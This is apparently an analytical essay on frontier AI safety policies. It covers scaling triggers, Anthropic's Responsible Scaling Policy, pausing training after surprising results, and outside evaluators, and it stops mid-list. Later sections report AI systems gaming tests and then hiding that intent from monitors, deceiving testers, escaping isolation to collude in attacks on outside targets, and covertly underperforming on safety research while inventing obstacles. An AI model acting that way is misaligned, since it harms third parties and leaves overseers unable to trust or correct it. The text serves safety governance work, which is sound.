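Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

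Companies could also manipulate a model's pre-training loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be higher as a result, making it look less capable than it was. They still think a loss limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development. They also think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a "viable safety case".

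How long a fixed limit lasts depends on the pace of research. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend in which OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.05 below the current loss would last more than two years at the old rate but less than four months at the new one. Developers would have to account for this when choosing the milestone, because safety research may not speed up along with other AI research.

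A trigger based on a forecast of a model's abilities lets the developer act before the model exists. The forecast can take account of everything the developer knows, including planned changes to post-training, but outsiders cannot see it unless the developer writes it down. Compute or loss is best used to decide when to test, a forecast to start slow work such as improving security, and an observed result to stop a run.

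### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already has a trigger based on expectation. Its threshold for AI that automates AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate.

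Anthropic must compare the pace with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, caused a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues.

"Double" means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a company normally triples its compute and its algorithms' efficiency each year, so its effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress means 81× growth in one year, not 18×. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which normally takes three years.

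If progress runs at *r* times the normal rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 9^r a year. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. At 1.97, effective compute grows about 76× a year, compared with 81× at 2, and no available measurement can distinguish the two rates. METR's later range for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, corresponds to growth of 27× to about 470× a year. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

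In its first share prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, citing its overall pace and its expectations for future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where research is heading.

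Zinner also explains why a trigger should allow for expectations. Test scores show faster progress only after the company has done the research that produced it, so a company that waited for a clear trend would always decide too late. In that respect the wording worked, since Anthropic acted before anyone could prove that progress had doubled.

The wording is also weak because "expect" has no probability or date attached. It could mean a 51 per cent chance within three years or near certainty within three months. Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also redacted forecasts for its future models from METR's public assessment. A better clause would apply when the company put at least a 50 per cent chance on 81× growth over the next 12 months, and would require the company to publish that estimate and later report the result.

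It is also unclear which duties the trigger brought into effect. Anthropic's policy attaches several duties to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross this threshold. For example, an outside reviewer must examine any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. But a company can meet the threshold through its rate of progress, even if no particular model crosses it. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic also dropped an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

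Anthropic's plans for this threshold, such as keeping records of all critical AI development, have no deadline counted from the determination. The company delayed a training run 20 days after it, but described the delay as voluntary.

### How large should the safety buffer be?

Version 1 of Anthropic's policy, quoted in Karnofsky's primer, required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. A model just below the threshold could then grow fourfold before its next test and still have a margin of 1.5×, so training could continue during testing.

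Version 2 kept the fourfold interval but dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer needed, and instead asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results. It also let up to six months of post-training improvements accumulate between assessments, rather than three, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones.

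A simple model shows how much the buffer depends on the forecast. Suppose a developer's best estimate is that danger begins at M times its current effective compute, and that its uncertainty is a factor of s in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The probability that danger begins before the developer has scaled up by a factor of m is:

P = Φ(ln(m/M)/ln s)

If the median M is 6× and the spread s is a factor of 2, the danger point has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 3× and 12×. The chance that it lies within the next 4× is Φ(−0.58), or 28 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that it lies within the next 2× is 6 per cent.

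| Uncertainty (s) | Danger within 4× | Danger within 2× | Buffer that keeps the 4× risk at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3% | Almost 0% | 5.8× |
| 2 | 28% | 6% | 12.5× |
| 3 | 36% | 16% | 24× |

A buffer of 6× is about right for a developer that can locate the danger point to within a factor of 1.25. Forecasts of loss may be that good, but nobody has shown that forecasts of dangerous abilities are. If the uncertainty is a factor of 2, the developer needs about twice the buffer. Version 2's explanation was therefore partly correct, but greater uncertainty is a reason to have a larger fixed buffer, not to have none.

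More frequent testing also helps, though less than the table suggests. If the company tests at 2× and learns only that the model is not yet dangerous, the chance that danger begins before 4× is 24 per cent, so the second step is almost as risky as the original fourfold one. The test at 2× is most useful if it shows how close the model is to becoming dangerous, so the company can stop or strengthen its safeguards. METR's example framework combines light tests at every doubling with full assessments at longer intervals, which takes less work than a full assessment at every doubling.

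Fixed calendar intervals between assessments become riskier when research speeds up. If effective compute grows 9× a year, it triples in six months. At 81× a year, it grows ninefold in that time, which takes the company past the most likely danger point in the example. METR's template requires an assessment at 4× growth or after six months, so at the faster pace a new assessment would be due in less than four months. The six-month limit is meant to catch improvements made after pretraining, which are hard to convert into compute, so a developer that believes progress has doubled should halve that limit.

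### Acting too early or too late

If a developer overestimates the danger, it pays for safeguards it does not need. Its researchers work more slowly, its filters block legitimate scientists, and after a few false alarms its staff may stop taking the tests seriously. If the developer underestimates the danger, it may expose the public to a model it can't adequately safeguard, or have to stop a training run halfway through, when stopping is most expensive.

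These costs determine how likely a danger should be before the developer acts. Suppose early safeguards cost $50 million whether or not the ability appears, and being unprepared costs $500 million if it does. Acting is worthwhile if the probability is above 50/500, or 10 per cent. The invented company that saw a 13 per cent chance that its model could break into well-defended networks should therefore prepare. But suppose the company would bear only $200 million of the damage and other people would bear the rest. If it considered only its own costs, it would wait until the probability reached 50/200, or 25 per cent. This is a good reason for outsiders to help set the trigger.

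Some early spending is useful even if the forecast is wrong. Karnofsky notes that many different threats call for the same protection, especially strong security for the model's weights, which would probably also help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. A filter for questions about one family of pathogens is a riskier investment. So a developer can commit to general security on a weak forecast and wait for better evidence before building more specific safeguards.

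Another way to deal with uncertainty is to apply safeguards until the developer can show that they are unnecessary. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a model to stay under the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it applied the stronger ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model required them. OpenAI later did much the same with its "High" safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

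Under precautionary activation, a company applies stronger safeguards when it is unsure whether a model needs them, so it doesn't have to settle a difficult scientific question before it acts. The decision still rests on judgement. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether staff had shown that a model was far enough from a threshold. The policy also required a follow-up assessment after activation to confirm that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

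Applying safeguards as a precaution is practical when they are ready, as they were for Opus 4, but much harder when nobody has built them. If a company cannot rule out that its model could automate AI research, and cannot yet protect the model's weights from the most powerful states, it has to stop or change its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A commitment that takes effect when capabilities are in doubt should therefore specify what the company will do if the doubt arises before the safeguards exist.

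### Precise rules or strong arguments

Anthropic currently recommends that developers "make a strong argument" at each threshold that the risk is contained. It gives likely safeguards but no fixed list, because it found such lists "overly rigid" for future models. Its experience partly supports this approach. Version 1 included details such as spending 1 per cent of compute on elicitation, and Anthropic found that specific methods could become outdated as research moved on. An argument can draw on all the evidence, including warning signs no one had thought to test for. It can also cover a model's tendencies, where a single pass mark would mean little.

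Anthropic acknowledges that when commitments are flexible, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Under its own policy, however, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make that decision.

Precise rules let outsiders check compliance without trusting the company's judgement. They can also alert other companies and governments to a risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had hoped that reaching a threshold would be an important moment for the whole industry. Anthropic would apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. A clear test result serves this purpose better than a long argument that experts can dispute.

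A precise rule does little to bind a company that can easily change it. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, though it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. GovAI's conclusion is persuasive for a rule that no company could keep, such as one requiring security that doesn't exist, but it is a weak reason to drop rules about when to test, whom to tell and how long a decision may take, because a company can follow those however capable its models become.

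A commitment can set a rule that triggers restrictions automatically, then allow the company to argue for lifting them. Under the rewritten clause about hacking, a model that solves half of the two-hour challenges automatically goes into restricted use. If the company believes the result is misleading, perhaps because the model had memorised similar problems, it can make that case to the auditor. If the auditor is not convinced within four weeks and the security is not in place, training stops. The auditor makes this decision because a company judging its own case could accept a weak argument and carry on training.

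## What should happen when a model surprises its developers during training?

A conditional commitment covers only the results its writers thought of, and training can produce others. Belfield argued that because nobody can perfectly predict a model's abilities from its inputs, companies should watch for surprises throughout a training run and tell their home governments in advance how they will monitor it.

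A developer can recognise a surprise only if it has written down what it expected. In version 1 of its policy, Anthropic promised to make an internal forecast before every training run, including the chance that the model would reach the next safety level. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing advanced AI much as the United States certifies aircraft. A regulator would have to authorise each large training run, and the authorisation would include estimates of how the model's abilities are expected to progress. Estimates made at checkpoints would then show how predictable the training was.

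Even a good forecast will produce some surprises by chance. Suppose a company tests seven checkpoints in five fields, and counts a score as surprising if the forecast gave a 5 per cent chance or less of a score that high. If the 35 results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 83 per cent. Successive checkpoints tend to share the same errors, so the actual chance is lower, but false alarms will still be common. The first steps of any response therefore have to be quick and easy enough for the company to take every time.

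### Four kinds of surprise

A model may turn out more capable than its developer forecast. If the capability is dangerous and the weights need better protection than the developer has, training should stop. If the protection is ready, the developer can put it in place and continue. If the model is ahead of the forecast but still far from any threshold, the developer only needs to revise its plan so that tests and security work happen earlier.

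When a model is less able than expected, its developer rarely needs to stop training for safety, but should find out why the model fell short. The test may be broken, the training may have a fault, the ability may emerge late and suddenly, or the model may be deliberately underperforming. The developer may also be tempted to add data, extend the run or spend more on reinforcement learning. Any of these changes makes the old forecast useless, so the developer should write a new one first. It should also keep testing on schedule, even if early scores are low.

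Sometimes a model develops an ability its developers didn't plan for, so they have no threshold for it and may have no test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a category for abilities that needed investigation but had no threshold yet, which listed only cyberattacks. METR's example framework suggests running light tests when a model shows new abilities on benchmarks, and calls for open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody predicted. The company should not give the model new users or tools until it knows how dangerous the new ability is. It can keep training if its security would be good enough even in the worst plausible case, and otherwise it should stop.

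A model can behave badly, such as by deceiving testers or getting round controls, even when its abilities match the forecast. Further training may remove the behaviour, strengthen it, or teach the model to hide it. The company should therefore stop the stage of training that seems to reward the behaviour, take away the model's tools, and look for the cause before resuming. If the lapse is minor and has an obvious cause, such as a badly written reward, the company need only correct it and test the model again.

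### When would the developer notice?

Suppose a company's last model used 10²⁶ FLOP and its next will use 10²⁷, spread evenly over 100 days. The company tests a checkpoint when the new model has used as much compute as the old one, and again each time that compute doubles. Each test takes seven days, and training continues during it.

| Test begins | Compute so far (FLOP) | Compute added during the test | Days until the next test |
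|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 10²⁶ | 70% | 10 |
| Day 20 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 35% | 20 |
| Day 40 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 18% | 40 |
| Day 80 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 9% | None before the run ends on day 100 |

Early in the run, test results are out of date when they arrive. The day-20 result comes back on day 27, when the model has had 35 per cent more compute. Late in the run, the results are more current, but the tests are too far apart. A dangerous ability that appeared on day 41 could go unnoticed until the test on day 80, and for those 39 days the weights would have only ordinary protection.

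Better algorithms make the last gap longer if the company counts effective compute, as METR's example framework does. With a recipe three times as efficient, the tests would fall on about days 3, 7, 13, 27 and 53, leaving the last 47 days without a test.

Under the fourfold and three-month rules in version 1 of Anthropic's policy, a run with the original recipe would need a test on day 40 and no other before day 100. A shorter calendar limit works better. If the company tests at every doubling or after 14 days, whichever comes first, it tests on days 10, 20, 34, 48, 62, 76 and 90. That makes seven tests instead of four, and after day 20 compute never grows by more than 70 per cent between tests.

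Calendar limits also catch improvements that use little compute. A round of reinforcement learning that adds a fifth to the total training compute will usually fall between two doublings, however much it improves the model. Better tools and prompts use no training compute. METR's example framework suggests further tests after each phase of post-training, before new teams get access, and before the model gets new tools. The EU's Code lets companies choose among trigger points like these.

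A test of an unfinished model can also miss abilities the finished one will have. Before post-training, a model follows instructions poorly and may be unable to use tools. Version 1 also warned that performance might not rise steadily with compute partway through a run. One reason is that developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which often makes the prediction error fall quickly. Anthropic therefore promised to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them, and suggested it might adjust the difficulty of the tasks.

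The effect can be large. If post-training and good elicitation improve scores as much as a tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier forecasting example, a raw checkpoint from day 80 would score about as well as a fully prepared one from day 8. The company can copy the checkpoint, lower the learning rate on the copy, post-train it briefly and test the result. These steps are part of the reason a serious test can take a week.

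### What Anthropic's first policy said

Version 1 of Anthropic's policy set out what would happen if a model triggered a warning test. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them before it continued. If they weren't, it would pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. The analysis could end in three ways:

- **The test was too cautious.** Anthropic would write new tests and amend its policy before resuming.
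- **The model was close to the next level.** Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- **The model had already passed the next level.** Anthropic would lock down the weights at once. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would meet to decide whether to delete them. A detailed investigation and a change of policy would follow.

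The policy thus covered cases where a model crossed a threshold by accident, and even allowed for destroying the model. It was less suited to the other surprises, because the procedure began with a test for an ability Anthropic had already defined.

Version 2.2, from 2025, relied more on temporary protection. Anthropic could, for example, move the weights to an isolated network until it had built the full safeguards. If no temporary measure was good enough, it would delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare. It also promised to compare any model in pretraining with the one it could not yet secure, and to pause pretraining if the new model became as capable.

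Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, listed as current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, has no schedule of tests during training and no sequence of steps for responding to the results. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require a pause. Unless an internal document sets out a procedure, staff who found an alarming result halfway through a run would have to work one out themselves.

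### A response in five steps

Combining the stricter parts of these policies, and filling the gaps, gives a procedure that would work for all four kinds of surprise.

1. **Save the checkpoint.** The team keeps the weights, the training settings, the position in the data and the test logs, so that others can reproduce the result. Anthropic's response procedures do not mention this step, perhaps because developers save checkpoints anyway. It conflicts with deleting dangerous weights. One compromise is to keep a single encrypted copy offline until the investigation ends, provided the company can protect even that.
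2. **Restrict access and secure the weights.** Only the test team may now use the model. Version 1 ordered a lockdown once Anthropic had found that the model was past the next level, but that finding could take weeks. Restricting access is quick and easy to reverse, so it should come before the analysis. Training also pauses if the security for the suspected level is not ready. METR's example framework requires such security before a company develops a model that reaches the level.
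3. **Repeat the test with better elicitation.** Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for testing models without their safety training, and for considering the tools and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could use. It allowed about a month for testing and the decision. A month of training after day 20 would add 150 per cent to the invented model's compute, so a company with a worrying result should not train while it waits.
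4. **Tell the decision-maker and any regulator.** Under version 2.2 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided, and Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ordinary protection. It set no deadline for that notice.
5. **Choose what to do next.** The company can continue, continue under stronger safeguards, return to an earlier checkpoint, or stop.

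The third step gives a company its best opportunity to explain away a bad result. Version 1 of Anthropic's policy had a useful defence against this. If Anthropic decided that a warning was a false alarm, it had to change the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming. An executive who wanted to dismiss the result would therefore have had to convince people outside the project.

The existing rules are weakest at the fourth step. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does name someone, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to approve relevant development decisions. But its 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis applies to models in internal use, so it may not cover a checkpoint that only testers have used. New York's 72-hour rule and California's 15-day rule apply to safety incidents, and an alarming test result may not count as one. A company could fix this by promising to report such a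 result to its decision-maker the same day and to its regulator within 72 hours, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

Outside evaluators working inside the company might learn of a surprise sooner. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators employee-like access so that they could report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei wrote that they had begun work by November.

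### Choosing among the four outcomes

If the repeat test shows a false alarm, the company can continue as before. If the ability is real and the safeguards exist, the company can continue with them in place. METR's example framework requires another risk assessment after new safeguards are in place and before the company proceeds, which would show whether the safeguards are good enough.

None of these frameworks describes a return to an earlier checkpoint, although developers do this for technical faults. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 20 sudden jumps in loss during the training of Google's largest language model at the time, which had not occurred in the smaller versions. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. They also trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint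 and saw no jump, so the data alone did not cause the jumps. Saved checkpoints let them test one explanation at a time, which investigators of a safety problem would also want to do.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint helps if the company then changes something. It works for bad behaviour that a faulty reward has encouraged, or for an ability that came from data the company can remove. If the ability came from general improvement, training the same way will produce it again. Going back from day 80 to day 40 loses 40 days of work, but with tests every 14 days the company could return to day 76 and lose only four. It would first have to check that the day-76 checkpoint was free of the problem, since an earlier test might have missed it.

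The company should stop training if it can neither contain the model nor explain what has happened. It should also set a time limit for the explanation and keep the run paused if the limit passes without one. Otherwise the company could gradually come to treat an inconclusive investigation as permission to continue.

### Surprises that developers have reported

In most cases that developers have published, the surprise was how a model behaved. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at OpenAI in which a reasoning model learned, during reinforcement learning, to pass programming tests without solving the problems. A weaker model that read its written reasoning caught the cheating much more reliably than one that saw only its actions.

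The researchers then tried penalising the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about its intention. A company that corrects bad behaviour as soon as it appears may therefore lose the ability to detect it. This is a reason to save the checkpoint before attempting a repair and to keep one detection method out of the training. OpenAI's safety framework at the time set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but none for cheating during training.

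According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined an early version of Opus 4 and advised against using it even inside the company because it deceived so often. Anthropic also found that early versions followed harmful instructions too readily, partly because it had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. It corrected the problem in later training. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for deception, so the test results on deception did not require the company to respond. Testing before training ends is valuable because the developer can still change the model.

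Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview before testing it, which is the right order. The policy in force at the time, version 2.2, did not require the 24-hour hold. A day of quick tests was too short to find the worst behaviour.

The most serious case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability and they attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. The test was meant to measure a capability, but it revealed a propensity to attack outsiders on the agents' own initiative. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had thresholds for hacking ability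 but none for this propensity.

The economic damage was small, but that is a poor guide to how a company should respond. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. When a model misbehaves partway through training, its developer should ask what harm the same behaviour could cause if the model had the abilities the developer forecasts for the finished version.

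In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as capabilities research. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning.

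OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Tests of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have given no warning, because that model had shown essentially no gap. The lower performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The fault was that the model did worse work without saying so. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

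A threshold for dangerous abilities would not catch this. A company could look for it by giving every checkpoint the same tasks under different descriptions, but small tests would often miss it. A tester needs about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 16 per cent. If a developer uses its newest model to write or grade safety tests, the same problem could make those tests worse without the developer knowing, so people or an older model should check the work.

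These cases suggest that a company should write its procedure to cover unexpected behaviour as well as unexpected abilities, and that reports from staff and outsiders should be able to trigger it. A procedure triggered only by scheduled tests would have missed the first signs of GPT-6 Astra's underperformance. Because developers choose which surprises to publish, these cases cannot show how common such surprises are.

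### What a pause costs

Stopping a training run causes fairly few engineering problems. Google's engineers interrupted PaLM's training about 20 times and still finished the model. The larger problems are unused chips, delayed revenue and falling behind competitors.

Suppose the chips for the hypothetical run cost $5 million a day. If they stood idle for 28 days, the company would lose $140 million. If it instead used them to serve customers, run small experiments or test the paused model, and that work recovered two-thirds of their value, the loss would fall to about $47 million. The company would also lose four weeks, almost a third of a three-month lead over its competitors. That might hurt the company more than the loss on the chips, and using the chips for other work would not win back the time.

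Preparation can reduce these costs. In version 1 of its policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to let customers keep the models they already had. A company can also plan other work for its chips before the run starts. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 came before pretraining began, so the company had no partly trained model to set aside.

Suppose one strange test result suggests danger on day 80 of a 100-day training run, when a competitor may be about to release its own model. Without a plan, somebody has to propose stopping and justify that to colleagues who have worked on the run for months. If the developers had agreed before training to pause after such a result, anyone who wanted to resume the run would have to explain why that was safe.

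Staff can also rehearse a plan. An exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may halt a run on a weekend, or that removing access takes two days instead of an hour. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to running exercises for emergencies, including a pause in training, and to warning staff that pauses might happen. The governance rules in version 3.4 do not include these exercises.

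A company can plan the first four steps without knowing what the surprise will be. Only the final choice depends on the details, and the company can agree beforehand to keep the run paused until someone makes that choice.

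## What would make developers keep such commitments?

A company that has agreed to pause training after an alarming result may no longer want to when one occurs. By then its executives will have a half-trained model, and a competitor may be about to release one, whereas they gave up nothing by making the promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that people sincerely prefer a plan in advance but no longer prefer it when they have to carry it out. A government that vows never to pay kidnappers has the same problem once someone is kidnapped.

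### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose companies A and B each get a worrying test result partway through a training run and must decide whether to pause for six months. The table gives the value of each outcome to each company, in billions of dollars.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 8 |
| **A continues** | A 8, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, would each get $6 billion if both paused but only $3 billion if both continued, partly because an accident at either company would hurt the other. Whatever B does, A is $2 billion better off if it continues, and the same is true for B, so both continue. An earlier promise to pause changes this only if breaking it would cost the company more than $2 billion in lost reputation.

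A company has reason to pause, even if its competitor doesn't, when continuing is dangerous enough to the company itself. Suppose continuing carries a 5 per cent chance of an accident that does $60 billion of damage. A company that had to pay for all the damage would expect to lose $3 billion by continuing, so it would pause whatever its competitor did. If it expected to pay for only a third, its expected loss would be $1 billion and it would carry on.

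A mutual promise can hold if breaking it is expensive. Suppose A and B agree to pause, and a company caught continuing while the other has paused must pay a fine. Each keeps its word if the expected fine is more than $2 billion. A fine slightly above that is enough if every violation is detected, but if only one in four is, the fine has to exceed $8 billion, far more than the EU's $1.5 billion maximum in the earlier example. Each company also needs some confidence that the other will pause. With an expected fine of $4 billion, A does better by pausing only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause too.

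Companies that face the same choice with every new model can also punish each other without a court. If A cheats, B stops pausing, so A gains $2 billion once but loses $3 billion in every later round. With these payoffs, the threat deters cheating as long as both companies think each round has at least a 40 per cent chance of being followed by another like it. It fails if a company believes its next model will put it ahead for good, which is more plausible once AI can automate AI research.

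Committing early also means giving up some freedom to adapt. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimated the resulting loss with an economic model of a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, the company lost little by fixing the shares before anyone knew how well safety research would work, unless the safety work also advanced capability. Moving computing from customers to safety research early reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent with a more optimistic starting point.

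Those percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The more useful result for commitments is that taking computing from customers did not change when new capabilities arrived. A company that kept such a promise would lose revenue but not fall behind in research, so it should be less tempted to break that promise than a promise to stop training.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, makes the company's promises conditional on what its competitors do. An appendix sets out three scenarios. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

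| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
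| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In the first scenario, no competitor is close enough to take advantage of a pause, and in the second, the competitors are already devoting resources to safety. These promises therefore apply where Anthropic would lose fairly little by keeping them. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, as B is when it continues.

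The second scenario is also hard to satisfy because it requires every relevant competitor to make a convincing case. If there were four competitors, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, all four would succeed only 41 per cent of the time. The first scenario may be just as rare because the leading American companies are so close together.

Anthropic probably could not verify either condition from outside. A competitor holds the best evidence about its own next model, and Anthropic itself redacted most of what METR found informative about Anthropic's pace of research. In November, Anthropic was uncertain whether its own newest model met the threshold, and that question would be much harder to answer about another company's unreleased model.

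Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that conditional pauses look easier to agree to than a pause by one company, but require executives to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, which companies seldom do. Irving proposes that one company pause first, on its own terms, and move its staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if the others did not follow.

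The invented companies show why this could be worth trying. If the payoffs build up evenly over the six months, a one-month trial pause costs A about $0.33 billion compared with racing throughout. If B then joins for the other five months, A gains $2.5 billion. The trial is therefore worthwhile if A thinks the chance that B will join is above about 13 per cent. But B may wait, since it knows that A will resume. And if B says it has joined, A still has to find out whether it has stopped.

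### Letting outsiders check

A company could show its competitors and the public that it is keeping its commitments by giving outsiders access, as Anthropic has done with its embedded evaluators. In September, Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, whose presence is required by a government that can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who works at Anthropic by invitation, for a fraction of what its employees earn, will eventually apply for a job there. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is "not meaningfully independent" and that Anthropic can revoke any authority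 it has.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports address part of this criticism. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and teams that depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for their revenue are excluded. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and they may publish their disagreements with its conclusions and redactions.

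The timing of reviews is a weakness. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, and any plans that depend on it, before the board receives it. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board's own review, but even that could be too late to influence the executives.

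METR has shown that an outside reviewer can publish unwelcome conclusions. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

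Private access mattered because METR saw examples, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. This is good evidence against the claim that an evaluator chosen by the company will only flatter it. But METR could not make Anthropic do anything, so Karpf's point about authority remains unanswered. If today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the finding also offers little reassurance about the next model.

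Staff are another check. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, so the contents are hard to keep secret. Anyone at Anthropic can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. However, these protections mainly help to expose breaches of the existing policy and do much less to stop the company from changing it.

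In September 2026 the White House obtained a broader promise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

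1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
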